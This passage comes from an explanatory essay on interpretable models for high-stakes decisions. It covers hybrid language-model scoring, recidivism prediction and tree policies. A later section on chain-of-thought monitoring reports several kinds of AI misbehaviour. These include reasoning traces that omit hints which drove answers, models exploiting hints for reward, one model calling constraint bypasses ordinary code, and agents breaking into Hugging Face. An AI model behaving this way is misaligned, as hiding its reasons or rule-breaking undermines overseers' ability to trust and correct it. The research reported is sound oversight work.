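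The two designs also support different conclusions about a decision. Suppose a bank uses a language model to write its reasons for refusing a loan. With Steerling-8B, a reviewer could see that a concept for a demographic group had contributed to a sentence, which would be a good reason to investigate. If no such concept appeared, the reviewer still couldn't rule out that the applicant's background had played a part, because the information might have passed through an unnamed concept or entered the transformer's earlier layers. A complete circuit could rule that out, since it would show everything the model had used. So far, researchers have found nearly complete circuits only for tasks about as simple as closing a quotation mark.

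## Can large models turn documents into inputs for a simple rule?

A court or a bank could also use an ordinary language model only to answer a fixed list of questions about a document, then turn the answers into a score with a short rule that anyone can read. Clerks already do something similar by hand for criminal records. If language models could answer the questions reliably, such rules would work on case notes and medical records as well as on tables.

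### An invented case

Suppose a probation officer has written this note about a man awaiting trial:

> The defendant is 24 and is charged with burglary. He was convicted of theft in 2019 and of shoplifting in 2021. He missed a court date in 2021 and says this was because he was in hospital. He has worked in a warehouse since January and lives with his sister.

The man, the questions and the points are fictional. A language model receives the note and five questions. It answers each question "yes", "no" or "not stated" and copies the passage that supports its answer.

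| Question | Answer | Passage | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is he under 25? | yes | "Aged 24" | 2 |
| Does he have two or more earlier convictions? | yes | "theft in 2019 and of shoplifting in 2021" | 2 |
| Has he ever missed a court date? | yes | "Missed a court date in 2021" | 1 |
| Does he have a job? | yes | "worked in a warehouse since January" | −1 |
| Does he use illegal drugs? | not stated | none | 1 if yes |

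The points add up to 4, and a score of 5 or more is high risk under the rule. Drug use would add a point, so the category depends on the missing answer.

A missing answer can't safely be counted as a "no". *Unknown is not normal* (2026), a paper on computing medical scores from doctors' notes, criticises the standard benchmark for this task because it treats anything a note doesn't mention as absent or normal. That can put a patient in a lower-risk category than the facts justify. It is safer to work out which missing facts could change the category and ask only for those. Here, a program can do this by computing the score with each possible answer. If the other four answers had added up to 2, drug use couldn't have changed the category, so nobody would need to ask about it.

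The language model is still a black box, but the officer can compare each of its answers with the note. If the model had returned only "high risk", she couldn't have checked it this way, because the note doesn't record what the man will do.

### Dividing the work

Researchers have tried several ways of splitting the work between a language model and a readable model. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (2022) uses the language model only to help build the readable model. One version grows a decision tree that checks a text for key phrases, and the language model adds similar phrases to each check. A tree that checks a film review for "well acted" might also check for "fine performances". The finished tree runs without the language model, so a person can read all of it. Such models did better on a range of text datasets than the same models without the added phrases.

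*Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023) keeps the language model in use and arranges its prompts in a decision tree. The model's response to each prompt determines which prompt comes next. The method was competitive with retraining the language model for the task, and some versions let a person follow the path to an answer.

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, applied the idea to embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs use to represent texts. The numbers in an ordinary embedding mean nothing to a person, but each number in theirs is the answer to a yes-or-no question. With these answers, they predicted people's brain activity in response to language significantly better than an established readable method did, while using very few questions. A successor from 2025 sorts texts into groups by meaning and has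 a language model write questions that tell the groups apart. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026), it is comparable to black-box embeddings.

A rule for a single decision needs only a few questions, but someone has to find good ones. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) automated the search in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*. Their program starts with a small set of questions, removes one, and shows a language model which phrases best predict the outcome in part of the data. The language model proposes replacement questions and answers them for every case. The program then uses the rest of the data to decide whether to accept one, so a bad suggestion does little harm. In one test, the researchers generated artificial outcomes from five known questions about real clinical notes. With 400 training notes, the method predicted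 those outcomes as well as a model given the five questions at the start.

Two recent medical hybrids differ in whether they still need a language model once they are built. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) uses language models to design a checklist with one point per item, which then works without them. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (2025) uses a language model to score each part of a patient's record and adds up the scores, reportedly without losing performance. A doctor could see how much each part contributed but not how the language model arrived at its score. Image classifiers that add up scores for the parts of a bird have the same limitation.

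### Appendicitis, heart failure and housing

The most complete comparison comes from medicine. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) uses hospital records of children with suspected appendicitis in Regensburg, Germany. A small language model, Llama 3.1, extracts 36 facts from a note, such as body temperature and the width of the appendix on ultrasound. A program deletes impossible values, such as a temperature above 42°C. Boosted trees, trained on 580 earlier patients, then make the prediction. The table gives results for about 200 other children from the same hospital.

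| What decides | Accuracy | Missed appendicitis | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, recorded facts | 89.5% | 1 | 20 |
| One decision tree, recorded facts | 87.0% | 8 | 18 |
| Logistic regression, recorded facts | 78.5% | 11 | 32 |
| **Boosted trees, facts extracted by Llama** | **85.1%** | **2** | **28** |
| OpenAI o3-pro, reading the note | 75.2% | 7 | 43 |
| GPT-5.5, reading the note | 74.8% | 17 | 34 |
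| Claude Opus 4.7, reading the note | 69.3% | 36 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1, reading the note | 66.3% | 21 | 47 |

Llama missed 21 cases when it made the diagnosis itself, but boosted trees using facts that Llama had extracted missed only 2. The trees were about four points less accurate with the extracted facts than with the recorded ones. The comparison with Llama alone favours the trees, because they had learned from hundreds of patients at the same hospital, while the language models had no examples. One of the 36 facts is the length of the hospital stay, which a doctor can't know when deciding whether to operate.

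The notes were also unusually easy to read. Bateni and Abdolali had no real notes, so they filled in a template from each child's record and had Llama rewrite it. The hybrid's language model was therefore reading its own writing, which lacked the abbreviations and copied passages of real hospital notes. The researchers also tested the system on children from a second hospital, but they report identical figures there for the hybrid and for a different model that used the recorded facts, which suggests a mix-up.

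The hybrid's final step isn't readable either, because it combines many trees. A single tree came within 2.5 points of the boosted trees on the recorded facts, so a readable version might perform almost as well, but no single tree was tested on extracted facts.

Feng and colleagues applied logistic regression, a readable final step, to data from real clinical notes. A hospital already had a model that used laboratory values and other structured data to predict which heart-failure patients would soon be readmitted, with an AUC of 0.60. The researchers combined its risk estimate with the answers to four questions about the notes, trained the combined model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 500 others. The AUC rose to 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.70, so the gain could be chance. Four clinicians rated the questions as more relevant than the old model's inputs, and said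 that some pointed to things the hospital could change, such as whether anyone had scheduled a follow-up appointment. The researchers don't report how well a language model would have predicted readmission directly.

In a social services study, a language model trained on past cases predicted outcomes more accurately than a random forest using structured fields. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, predicted which of four levels of housing each of 471 clients of a street outreach organisation would reach. The random forest was right 61.2% of the time. Language models given a basic prompt and no training on the task reached at most 47.0%, even with a summary of the outreach workers' notes added to the structured fields. After training, the larger language model reached 70.2% without the summaries and 68.6% with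 them.

The trained model's lead amounts to about six people, because the test set had only about 71 clients. The notes can't explain that lead, because the summaries didn't improve the model's accuracy. The summaries did reduce the average gap between demographic groups in how often the model correctly identified each outcome, from 7.1 to 2.1 percentage points. Some of the random forest's inputs, such as whether a client had refused services, had already come from the notes, so the forest was close to a hybrid. When the prompt stressed the best housing a client had reached before 2019, the smaller untrained model's accuracy rose from 33.1% to 61.5%. A rule with that single input might have matched the random forest, but Lee and colleagues didn't try one.

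These results are hard to generalise. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested language models with no task-specific training on 316 tabular prediction tasks. Performance varied widely, even between tasks from the same dataset, so anyone using such a model needs to check it against known outcomes first.

### Can language models predict reoffending?

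In most tests on recidivism, a language model makes the prediction directly. An early example, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), gave models 50 defendants from the COMPAS data with their outcomes, then had them predict the outcomes of others from short descriptions. By one measure of fairness between racial groups, the largest models were slightly worse than COMPAS.

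In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024), Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues used three language models, including GPT-4o, to predict reoffending from descriptions of 1,000 Broward County defendants. The models' average accuracy was less than two percentage points below that of COMPAS, and the best of them came close to COMPAS only when the prompt mentioned the defendant's race. Dressel and Farid's two-input formula is about as accurate as COMPAS, so the language models offered no advantage over a short rule. All three also predicted reoffending more often than it happened.

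The models' predictions matched those of untrained people 83 to 87% of the time, but those of COMPAS only 60 to 67%. More worryingly, attaching a placeholder picture with no information about the defendant changed the predictions of the two models that accept images. Such a picture can't change the prediction of a rule that uses only age and prior convictions.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used data on defendants assigned to different judges. A language model's predictions of reoffending added no explanatory power to the recorded facts, which were barely predictive themselves.

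In all of these tests, researchers turned rows of a table into sentences, so the language models had no more information about the defendants than a simple rule would have. The case for using language models is stronger if free text contains information missing from the table. *Recidivism and Peer Influence with LLM Text Embeddings*, by Nath, Hong and colleagues, examines some 100,000 short messages in which residents of low-security facilities praised or corrected each other. A later version, *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025), reports that adding embeddings of the messages raised AUC by 23% in the women's unit, and by about 30% in both units when the messages were grouped by recipient. For example, a 23% increase would raise an AUC of 0.55 to 0.68.

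This is a large gain, but the model without messages used only what was on record when residents arrived. The messages also show how people behaved afterwards, and a few structured facts about that period, such as rule violations, might have helped too. The embeddings consist of 768 unnamed numbers, so Nath and colleagues also sorted the messages into a few classes they had defined. That brings the method closer to the hybrid design, but the gains above are for the embeddings.

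The best result for a language model deciding directly comes from Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*. They had seven language models judge the risk of rearrest from transcripts of 113 parole hearings, and compared them with a machine learning model trained on 91 administrative facts about each of 4,000 cases. GPT-5 did better than the trained model, even though it had no training on arrest outcomes, but the reasons it gave did not reliably explain its predictions. With 113 cases, an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the result needs repeating on a larger sample.

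If it holds up, it is a problem for both the hybrid design and rules on structured fields. Laqueur and Copus note that traditional methods can't use rare details specific to one case. A fixed list of questions has the same weakness, because somebody has to think of each question in advance. For example, a man might tell the board that he plans to move in with his accomplice, and the list may not include a question that covers this.

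Free text doesn't always help, however. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tried to predict how children who did not return to their birth parents would leave the system. They could not do so from either the standard risk scores or the caseworkers' notes.

The most important test would compare three ways of predicting reoffending: a hybrid that applies a short rule to a language model's answers, the language model deciding directly, and a rule that uses structured fields. Nobody appears to have published this test, so the evidence that the hybrid works in criminal justice is indirect, and most of it comes from medicine.

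### Five answers at 95%

When a language model extracts the inputs for a readable rule, the extraction step is still opaque. Suppose the rule needs answers to five questions, and the model answers each correctly 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, all five answers are right in about 77% of cases (0.95⁵). With 20 questions, the figure drops to about 36%.

Bateni and Abdolali's study gives a real example of errors adding up, although they arose when Llama rewrote the notes, before any extraction. The researchers checked 31 rewritten notes, each with about 20 facts, against the records. Only 3.4% of the facts were wrong or missing, but 17 of the 31 notes contained at least one error.

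Not every wrong answer changes the decision. Suppose the officer adds to her note that the man doesn't use drugs, so his correct score is 4. A mistake about his job or drug use would raise his score to 5 and make him high risk, but a mistake about his age, convictions or missed court date would lower it and leave him in the same category. If each answer is right 95% of the time, there is a 23% chance of at least one mistake but only about an 8% chance that he ends up in the wrong category.

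Errors probably aren't independent, either. If they tend to occur together, as in badly scanned files, more than 77% of files will be free of them. It would be worse if the language model often misread the files of one group, such as people who spoke through an interpreter, because an average of 95% wouldn't show this. An office can check for such a pattern by having people answer the same questions for a sample of files from each group. The human answers won't be perfect, since clerks also make mistakes when filling in COMPAS forms.

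*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) considers what could happen if language models filled in probation services' risk assessment forms. A court may imprison someone who should have stayed free if the assessed risk is too high, or let someone dangerous go free if it is too low.

A "yes" is usually quick to check because the language model can point to a passage, but checking a "no" means reading the whole file for evidence against it. *Project recon*, a Stanford dissertation that extracted data from parole transcripts and analysed it with regressions, covers 35,105 California hearings and about five million pages, or roughly 140 pages per hearing. A checker who must read 140 pages to confirm one "no" saves no time by using a language model. One remedy is to show the answers to the defendant's lawyer, who knows the case and has good reason to look for mistakes that hurt the client.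 The lawyer has no reason to report mistakes that help the client, so the office would still need to check some files in full.

A language model that reads a document perfectly still only reproduces what somebody wrote down. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023), a study of child welfare, found that agencies watch parents excessively and that the notes reflect this imbalance of power. It advises caution about feeding such notes to language systems. A caseworker who visits one family twice as often as another will probably record more problems there, and a language model can extract them all correctly.

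### When the answer is a judgement

Two careful readers of the same transcript may disagree about whether a man "shows remorse", because that is a judgement rather than a matter of fact like whether he has missed a court date.

Büschken, Donnelly and colleagues (2026), in *On the role of parole candidates' language in parole board hearings*, had GPT-4.1 make such judgements. It received everything a candidate had said at a hearing in Nevada or Kentucky, wrote a summary, and rated the candidate's remorse on a scale up to 10. Other prompts covered qualities such as evasiveness. The ratings went into a logistic regression together with facts about the crime and the candidate. This is the closest thing in criminal justice to the hybrid design, but the regression predicts whether the board will grant parole, and a board can be wrong about who will reoffend.

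To check the ratings, the researchers counted expressions of remorse. Candidates rated 1 or 2 used at most one on average, and those rated 9 or 10 used more than seven. This shows that the ratings follow what candidates say, but a candidate can learn to say the right things. How remorse is measured also seems to matter. In an earlier study of 754 California hearings, human coders recorded only whether a candidate had expressed remorse, and their answers were not significantly related to the board's decisions.

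When a rating is a judgement, a reader can't tell what went into it. A 7 instead of a 6 might reflect the candidate's regret, fluency or education, and no passage in the transcript would show which. Graded concept scores in image classifiers have the same problem, and Feng and colleagues warn that people can't easily check them.

When Büschken and colleagues added the language ratings, the link between a sex offence and refusal of parole became much weaker, and the associations with race and age changed too. Perhaps people convicted of sex offences really do express less remorse, but GPT-4.1 may also have rated some of them lower because of the offence, since candidates talk about their crimes. The regression can't distinguish these explanations. This matters for a rule that people are supposed to read, because the rule could likewise give race no points and still treat racial groups differently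 through the remorse rating.

Language models may also rate risk higher than people do. Farber (2025), in *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, compared three language models with three criminologists on ten invented cases. The models gave an average risk rating of 3.4 out of 5, and the criminologists 2.8. The models put more weight on a person's history, and the criminologists on recent improvement. The cases had no real outcomes, so nobody can say which ratings were more accurate. But if an agency set its cut-off using human ratings and then switched to a language model, more people would probably score above it, even though the rule itself would not have changed.

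Designers can replace a judgement about remorse with narrower questions, such as whether the candidate wrote a letter of apology or blamed the victim for the crime. A reader could check the file for the letter, and would have a specific passage to discuss when deciding whether the candidate blamed the victim. But a board asks about remorse to learn whether the person has changed, and someone can write a letter of apology without having changed.

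## What would make an agent's decisions readable?

In a common thought experiment, a patient must choose between an accurate robotic surgeon that nobody understands and a less accurate human one. Rudin and colleagues replied in their 2021 survey that the choice is moot once someone builds an interpretable robotic surgeon. They saw "no reason to believe" that this surgeon would be worse than a black box, because interpretable models can solve even the most difficult computer vision benchmarks.

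That evidence is weak even for the visual part of surgery. The interpretable image classifiers that come closest to black boxes in accuracy often still trail them by a point or more, work with fixed lists of classes, and are readable only in their last step. Surgery also involves deciding where to cut, noticing that the bleeding is heavier than expected, and changing the plan. A display could correctly show which tissue the system identified as an artery without showing why the system cut to the left of that tissue.

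A robotic surgeon is an agent, and agents are harder to compare than classifiers. In Broward County, researchers could test a new rule on old records, because the records showed who had faced a new charge, whatever the rule predicted. A recording of an operation can't be used to test a new robotic surgeon this way. If the new system would have cut somewhere else, the rest of the recording shows the results of a cut it wouldn't have made. The recording also isn't the only correct answer, since two operations can differ at every step and both succeed. Small disadvantages at each step also add up over an operation.

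Rudin and colleagues list readable agents among the ten unsolved challenges in the same survey. They knew of no general method that performs well and makes an agent's actions or intent transparent. They also ask under what assumptions an interpretable agent as accurate as a black box exists, although in their remark about the surgeon they assume that such an agent does exist. Results on photographs don't show that an interpretable surgeon can be as good as a black box, though nobody has shown that it must be worse.

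### Policies written as trees

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. Many agents learn theirs through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In an example from the survey, a system that manages type 1 diabetes receives data such as the patient's diet, exercise and weight, chooses a dose of insulin, and earns a reward when the patient's blood sugar is healthy. The policy is often a neural network, but it can also be a decision tree. A program starts at the top of the tree, compares one number with a threshold, goes left or right, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf that gives an action.

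The usual methods for growing trees need examples of right answers, and a reward doesn't supply them. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, took the answers from a neural network. Their method, VIPER, distils the network into a tree:

1. Train a network to do the task by trial and error.
2. Let the network play, and record each situation and the action it chose.
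3. Fit a decision tree to these records.
4. Let the tree play. Its mistakes lead to situations the network would not have got into, so record what the network would do there and add this to the data.
5. Fit a new tree to all the data. Repeat many times and keep the tree that performs best.

Some of the network's choices matter much more than others, so VIPER gives each recorded situation a weight:

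weight = expected score from here − expected score after the worst possible action

Suppose the network predicts a 5-point win in a game of Pong. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst move might lower the predicted margin to 4, so the weight is 1. If the ball is at the far end of the screen, the worst move might lower it only to 4.99, so the weight is 0.01. The data used to fit the tree will contain the critical moment about a hundred times as often as the harmless one. With this weighting, a tree needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves) to play Pong perfectly, while a tree fitted by an older method without the weighting needed 7,967.

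Bastani and colleagues also proved a limit on how much performance a closely related method can lose. The loss is at most roughly the number of steps times the average weighted error, so doubling the length of a task doubles the possible loss. Under the older method's guarantee, the possible loss can quadruple, because one wrong move at a critical moment may forfeit all later reward. The evidence for trees is experimental, because they lack a mathematical property that the proof strictly requires.

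The four tasks included cart-pole, where the policy moves a cart to keep the pole on it from falling, and half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tests among them | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 15 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 384 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,878 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

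The trees and the networks all get perfect scores on cart-pole and both versions of Pong. On half-cheetah, the tree scores 4% lower than the network.

### Where trees stop being readable

The cart-pole tree is easy to understand because it has only one test and two actions. In the Atari Pong tree, a person can trace any single move in at most 16 comparisons, the tree's maximum depth, but would have to read all 384 tests to know how the tree plays in general. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one can always work out which rules led to an action, but people can't carry out a deep tree's computation themselves, so deep trees are not interpretable in the stricter sense.

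In Pong, a smaller tree with 127 nodes scored 20, one point less than perfect play, which required six times as many nodes. A person who wanted to read the whole policy might well accept that loss. The trees' size is partly due to the method. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't make the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Better searches should produce smaller trees, but half-cheetah would need an enormous improvement, and it is still a far simpler task than surgery.

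Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly so that a computer could check them, rather than for people to read. When they tried to prove that their tree for simplified Pong never loses, the checking program found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The tree was easier to repair than a neural network would have been. They found the part responsible, added one test at the top, and proved in under five seconds that the corrected tree never loses.

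The original network didn't have this flaw. If the network had kept choosing the actions and the tree had only explained them, the tree would have described a mistake that the network doesn't make. Rudin and colleagues class VIPER as a post-hoc approximation, which is right when the tree only describes a network. When the tree chooses the actions itself, a person can read the rules that determine them.

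The Atari tree also had simpler inputs than the network, which played from images. The tree received seven numbers extracted from those images, such as the ball's position and velocity. SCoBots, a family of concept-based game agents, also work from descriptions of on-screen objects. Their designers convert a trained network into a set of rules that matches it.

Another approach is to write the policy as a short program. Rudin and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Verma and others that expresses policies in a programming language people can read. The programs also worked in environments not used in training, but performed slightly worse than the networks they imitated. Rudin and colleagues suggest this may be because the programs were approximations of a network, or because no short program performs that well. The method can't work from images without a separate step that extracts the objects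 and their relations. Bastani and colleagues add that networks outperform such programs even on cart-pole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

Trees and programs can therefore match networks when a few named numbers describe the situation and there are only a few possible actions. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents acting at once. But an agent built on a language model reads documents and web pages, and it can take too many actions to list as the leaves of a tree, because they include any command or program it can write.

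### When does a model have to reason in text?

Agents built on language models usually leave another kind of record, called a reasoning trace. Before each action, the model writes text about what it has found and what it plans to do next. An agent repairing a program might write that a test fails because two functions use different date formats, and then change one of them. People can read the trace without special training. Unlike an explanation generated after the answer, the trace can affect what the model does, because it becomes part of the model's input.

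How much the trace reveals depends on whether the model needs it. A transformer produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence per token. For a longer calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person might need paper for 347 × 826 but not for 7 × 8. If the whole calculation fits into one pass, the model doesn't need the trace, and it may reach an answer first and then write a justification for it, or write nothing.

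A model's written reasoning can be inaccurate even when the model needs it to reach an answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that a model may need the extra passes that come with writing, even though the words don't describe what it computes in them. The words could also carry information that an ordinary reader can't see.

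The range of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning has grown quickly. In tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute gave models competition mathematics problems to answer without any written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol was right half the time on problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did as well on problems that take 30.9 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

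High-stakes decisions aren't always difficult in this sense. A list of three short rules predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, so a language model needs little written reasoning to make the same prediction. The decisions for which Rudin demands interpretable models may therefore be among those where a model least needs a trace and can most easily write reasons that played no part in its decision. In the study of parole hearings, GPT-5's stated reasons did not reliably explain its predictions.

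### Do traces mention what drove the answer?

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons for an answer, so they introduce one themselves. The best-known experiment of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and others. Young (2026) describes its design in *Lie to Me* and repeats it with other models. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the hint changes the answer, the researchers check whether the model mentions the hint in its reasoning trace.

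Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left it out tended to be longer, so detail is not evidence that a trace is honest. In another part of the study, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, and they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young tested 12 models with public weights, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the models mentioned the hint at rates from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. This is encouraging because it suggests that large models can have fairly faithful reasoning traces if developers train them well.

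How often traces acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. Across all 12 models, the rate was 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with the user. In an experiment that Young also describes, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles with hints. Its traces acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A reader who learns to trust a model's traces in one setting may therefore be wrong to trust them in another.

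These percentages are inexact because they depend on how one decides whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A simple keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would usually not see one.

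Planted hints are also artificial, but the problem occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes another test, which uses contradictory questions. If a model answers both that one river is longer than another and that it is shorter, with a different argument each time, the arguments can't both be the source of its answers. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

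Even 90% is poor compared with the CORELS list, which always shows the reader everything that affected the prediction. When a trace mentions no hint, the reader can't tell whether the hint had no influence or the trace left that influence out.

### What a reader can still learn

Baker and others have argued that a trace can be useful even if it is incomplete. For example, if an agent does badly at a research task, its actions alone may not show whether it tried, but its trace might. Davies and Bearman recount that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said its trace-monitoring system would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

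OpenAI researchers had already proposed a way to measure this kind of usefulness in *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, has to answer a question about what the first one did. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes three types of question:

- **Influence:** Did a change that the researchers made, such as adding a hint, affect the answer?
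- **Method:** Which steps did the model take, on a problem with only a few possible solutions?
- **Result:** Does the output have a certain property, such as cheating on a coding task?

The monitor receives the trace, the actions or both. Its score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

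Longer traces generally made monitoring more successful, and monitors that could read the trace did much better than those that saw only actions. This is compatible with the finding that unfaithful traces were longer, because that study measured faithfulness rather than monitoring success. A model that writes more of its working gives a monitor more information, even if some of the longest traces on multiple-choice questions are elaborate justifications.

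In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate reasoning traces for legibility, meaning whether a person could follow them, and coverage, meaning whether they contained all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Several frontier models did well on both. Good coverage doesn't prove faithfulness, however, since a complete argument may still not be the one that produced the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), researchers from several competing companies, call readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" in the title of their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

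In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitors did substantially worse reading Astra's traces than reading GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's traces were harder to monitor at most lengths, but most of the overall gap arose because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly so. Much of the gap closed when both models wrote at length. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

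Some of the difference remained in long traces. In one test on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the trace looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers did cite the opinion more often than Sol's. In short traces, part of the difference came from wording. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by breaking a constraint, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same workaround as an ordinary way of organising code. OpenAI doesn't take Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but the wording makes the trace harder to interpret.

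Legibility is declining too. The AI Security Institute found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than earlier models and uses more unclear phrases, though people can generally follow it. When OpenAI published another case of misbehaving agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original traces. Either the interpretation or the trace itself may be wrong. Google DeepMind also describes its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, according to Davies and Bearman, but says its reasoning remains legible and informative.

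Most outsiders can't read the original traces. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed developers' products in May, reports that OpenAI gives customers summaries of the reasoning, and that some of Anthropic's models leave it out by default. Even the AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A trace resembles COMPAS in that secrecy keeps people from checking something they could probably understand.

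### The cost of keeping reasoning in text

Short rules and sparse networks are readable because their designers restrict them, which can reduce performance. Writing out reasoning in text at first improved performance instead, and made many recent models so capable. On hard problems, the more readable system also performed better.

That holds only as long as models reason best in text. A model has to condense the thousands of numbers it has computed into one token before it can start again from its first layer. Researchers have built experimental models that carry the numbers forward instead, and Davies and Bearman expect that removing this conversion to text could make models considerably more efficient and capable. They know of no frontier model confirmed to work this way. Press reports suggested that Astra has a looped design, which runs the text through the same layers several times before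 writing a token, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this.

A developer who keeps a model's reasoning in text gives up whatever designs without that constraint would add. This loss is the closest counterpart to accuracy lost to interpretability, but it is hard to measure. Guide Labs could train small models with and without its concept module and compare them. No frontier developer seems to have published a similar comparison between a model that has to reason in text and an equally expensive one that doesn't, so the loss could be near zero or very large.

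The extra time and computing that longer traces require are more predictable. If an agent takes 50 steps and writes 100 tokens per second, it spends about four minutes writing with 500 tokens of reasoning per step. With 2,000 tokens per step, it spends about 17 minutes, and the computing bill for writing is four times as high. A developer might also choose a less capable model that has to write more to solve the same problem. These increases are small compared with the 100 to 1,000 times as much computing that weight-sparse models need, but a company running millions of agents would notice them.

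Someone also has to read the traces. People can't do this for every agent, so OpenAI uses other models to monitor Astra whenever it uses tools, which it says takes significant compute. The monitoring models are themselves black boxes, and people see only the cases they flag.

Developers who want informative traces are also limited in how they can train a model. If they penalise the model for writing about misbehaviour, it may learn to leave the misbehaviour out of the trace and misbehave anyway. They therefore have to avoid penalising what appears in the traces, even when it would embarrass the company if published.

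OpenAI released Astra despite the decline, arguing that its behaviour matters more than how well people can monitor it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is good news if the flags are reliable. But to the extent that they depend on traces, a model that writes less about its reasons will also draw fewer flags.

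OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in readability past a certain limit, which it hasn't specified, unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well. Davies and Bearman think that most frontier developers value readable reasoning but may hesitate to make sacrifices for it unless they're assured that their competitors will too.

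## Can after-the-fact explanations of advanced models be trusted?

An agent writes its reasoning trace before it acts. Most other explanations of a black box come afterward, from a second model or a method applied to the finished system. Rudin rejected such explanations for high-stakes decisions, but nobody knows how to build an interpretable frontier system, so these explanations may be all users get.

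### Either unnecessary or sometimes wrong

Rudin argues that if an explanation captured everything a black box computes, people could use the explanation instead of the black box. Any other explanation must misdescribe the black box somewhere. If explanations agree with the black box 90% of the time, they are wrong 10% of the time, and people who can't tell which ones are wrong can't trust any of them.

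A worse problem than the 90% figure is that two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Anyone who has both models can run them on the same defendant and compare their answers, but this doesn't show whether the reasons match, which Rudin considers more important. Suppose a black box predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model that uses race could give nearly the same predictions. If the second model were used to explain the first, a defendant would hear that he is high risk because he is black, although the black box never used his race. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

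Her argument is weaker against explanations that describe only part of a model's behavior. The statement "You would have got the loan with $5,000 more income" can be true of a model with a billion parameters, even though nobody could use it in place of the model. A partial explanation can be correct, but people may learn very little from it.

### ProPublica's regression

Rudin's main example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which presents two kinds of evidence. One is a count of errors. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

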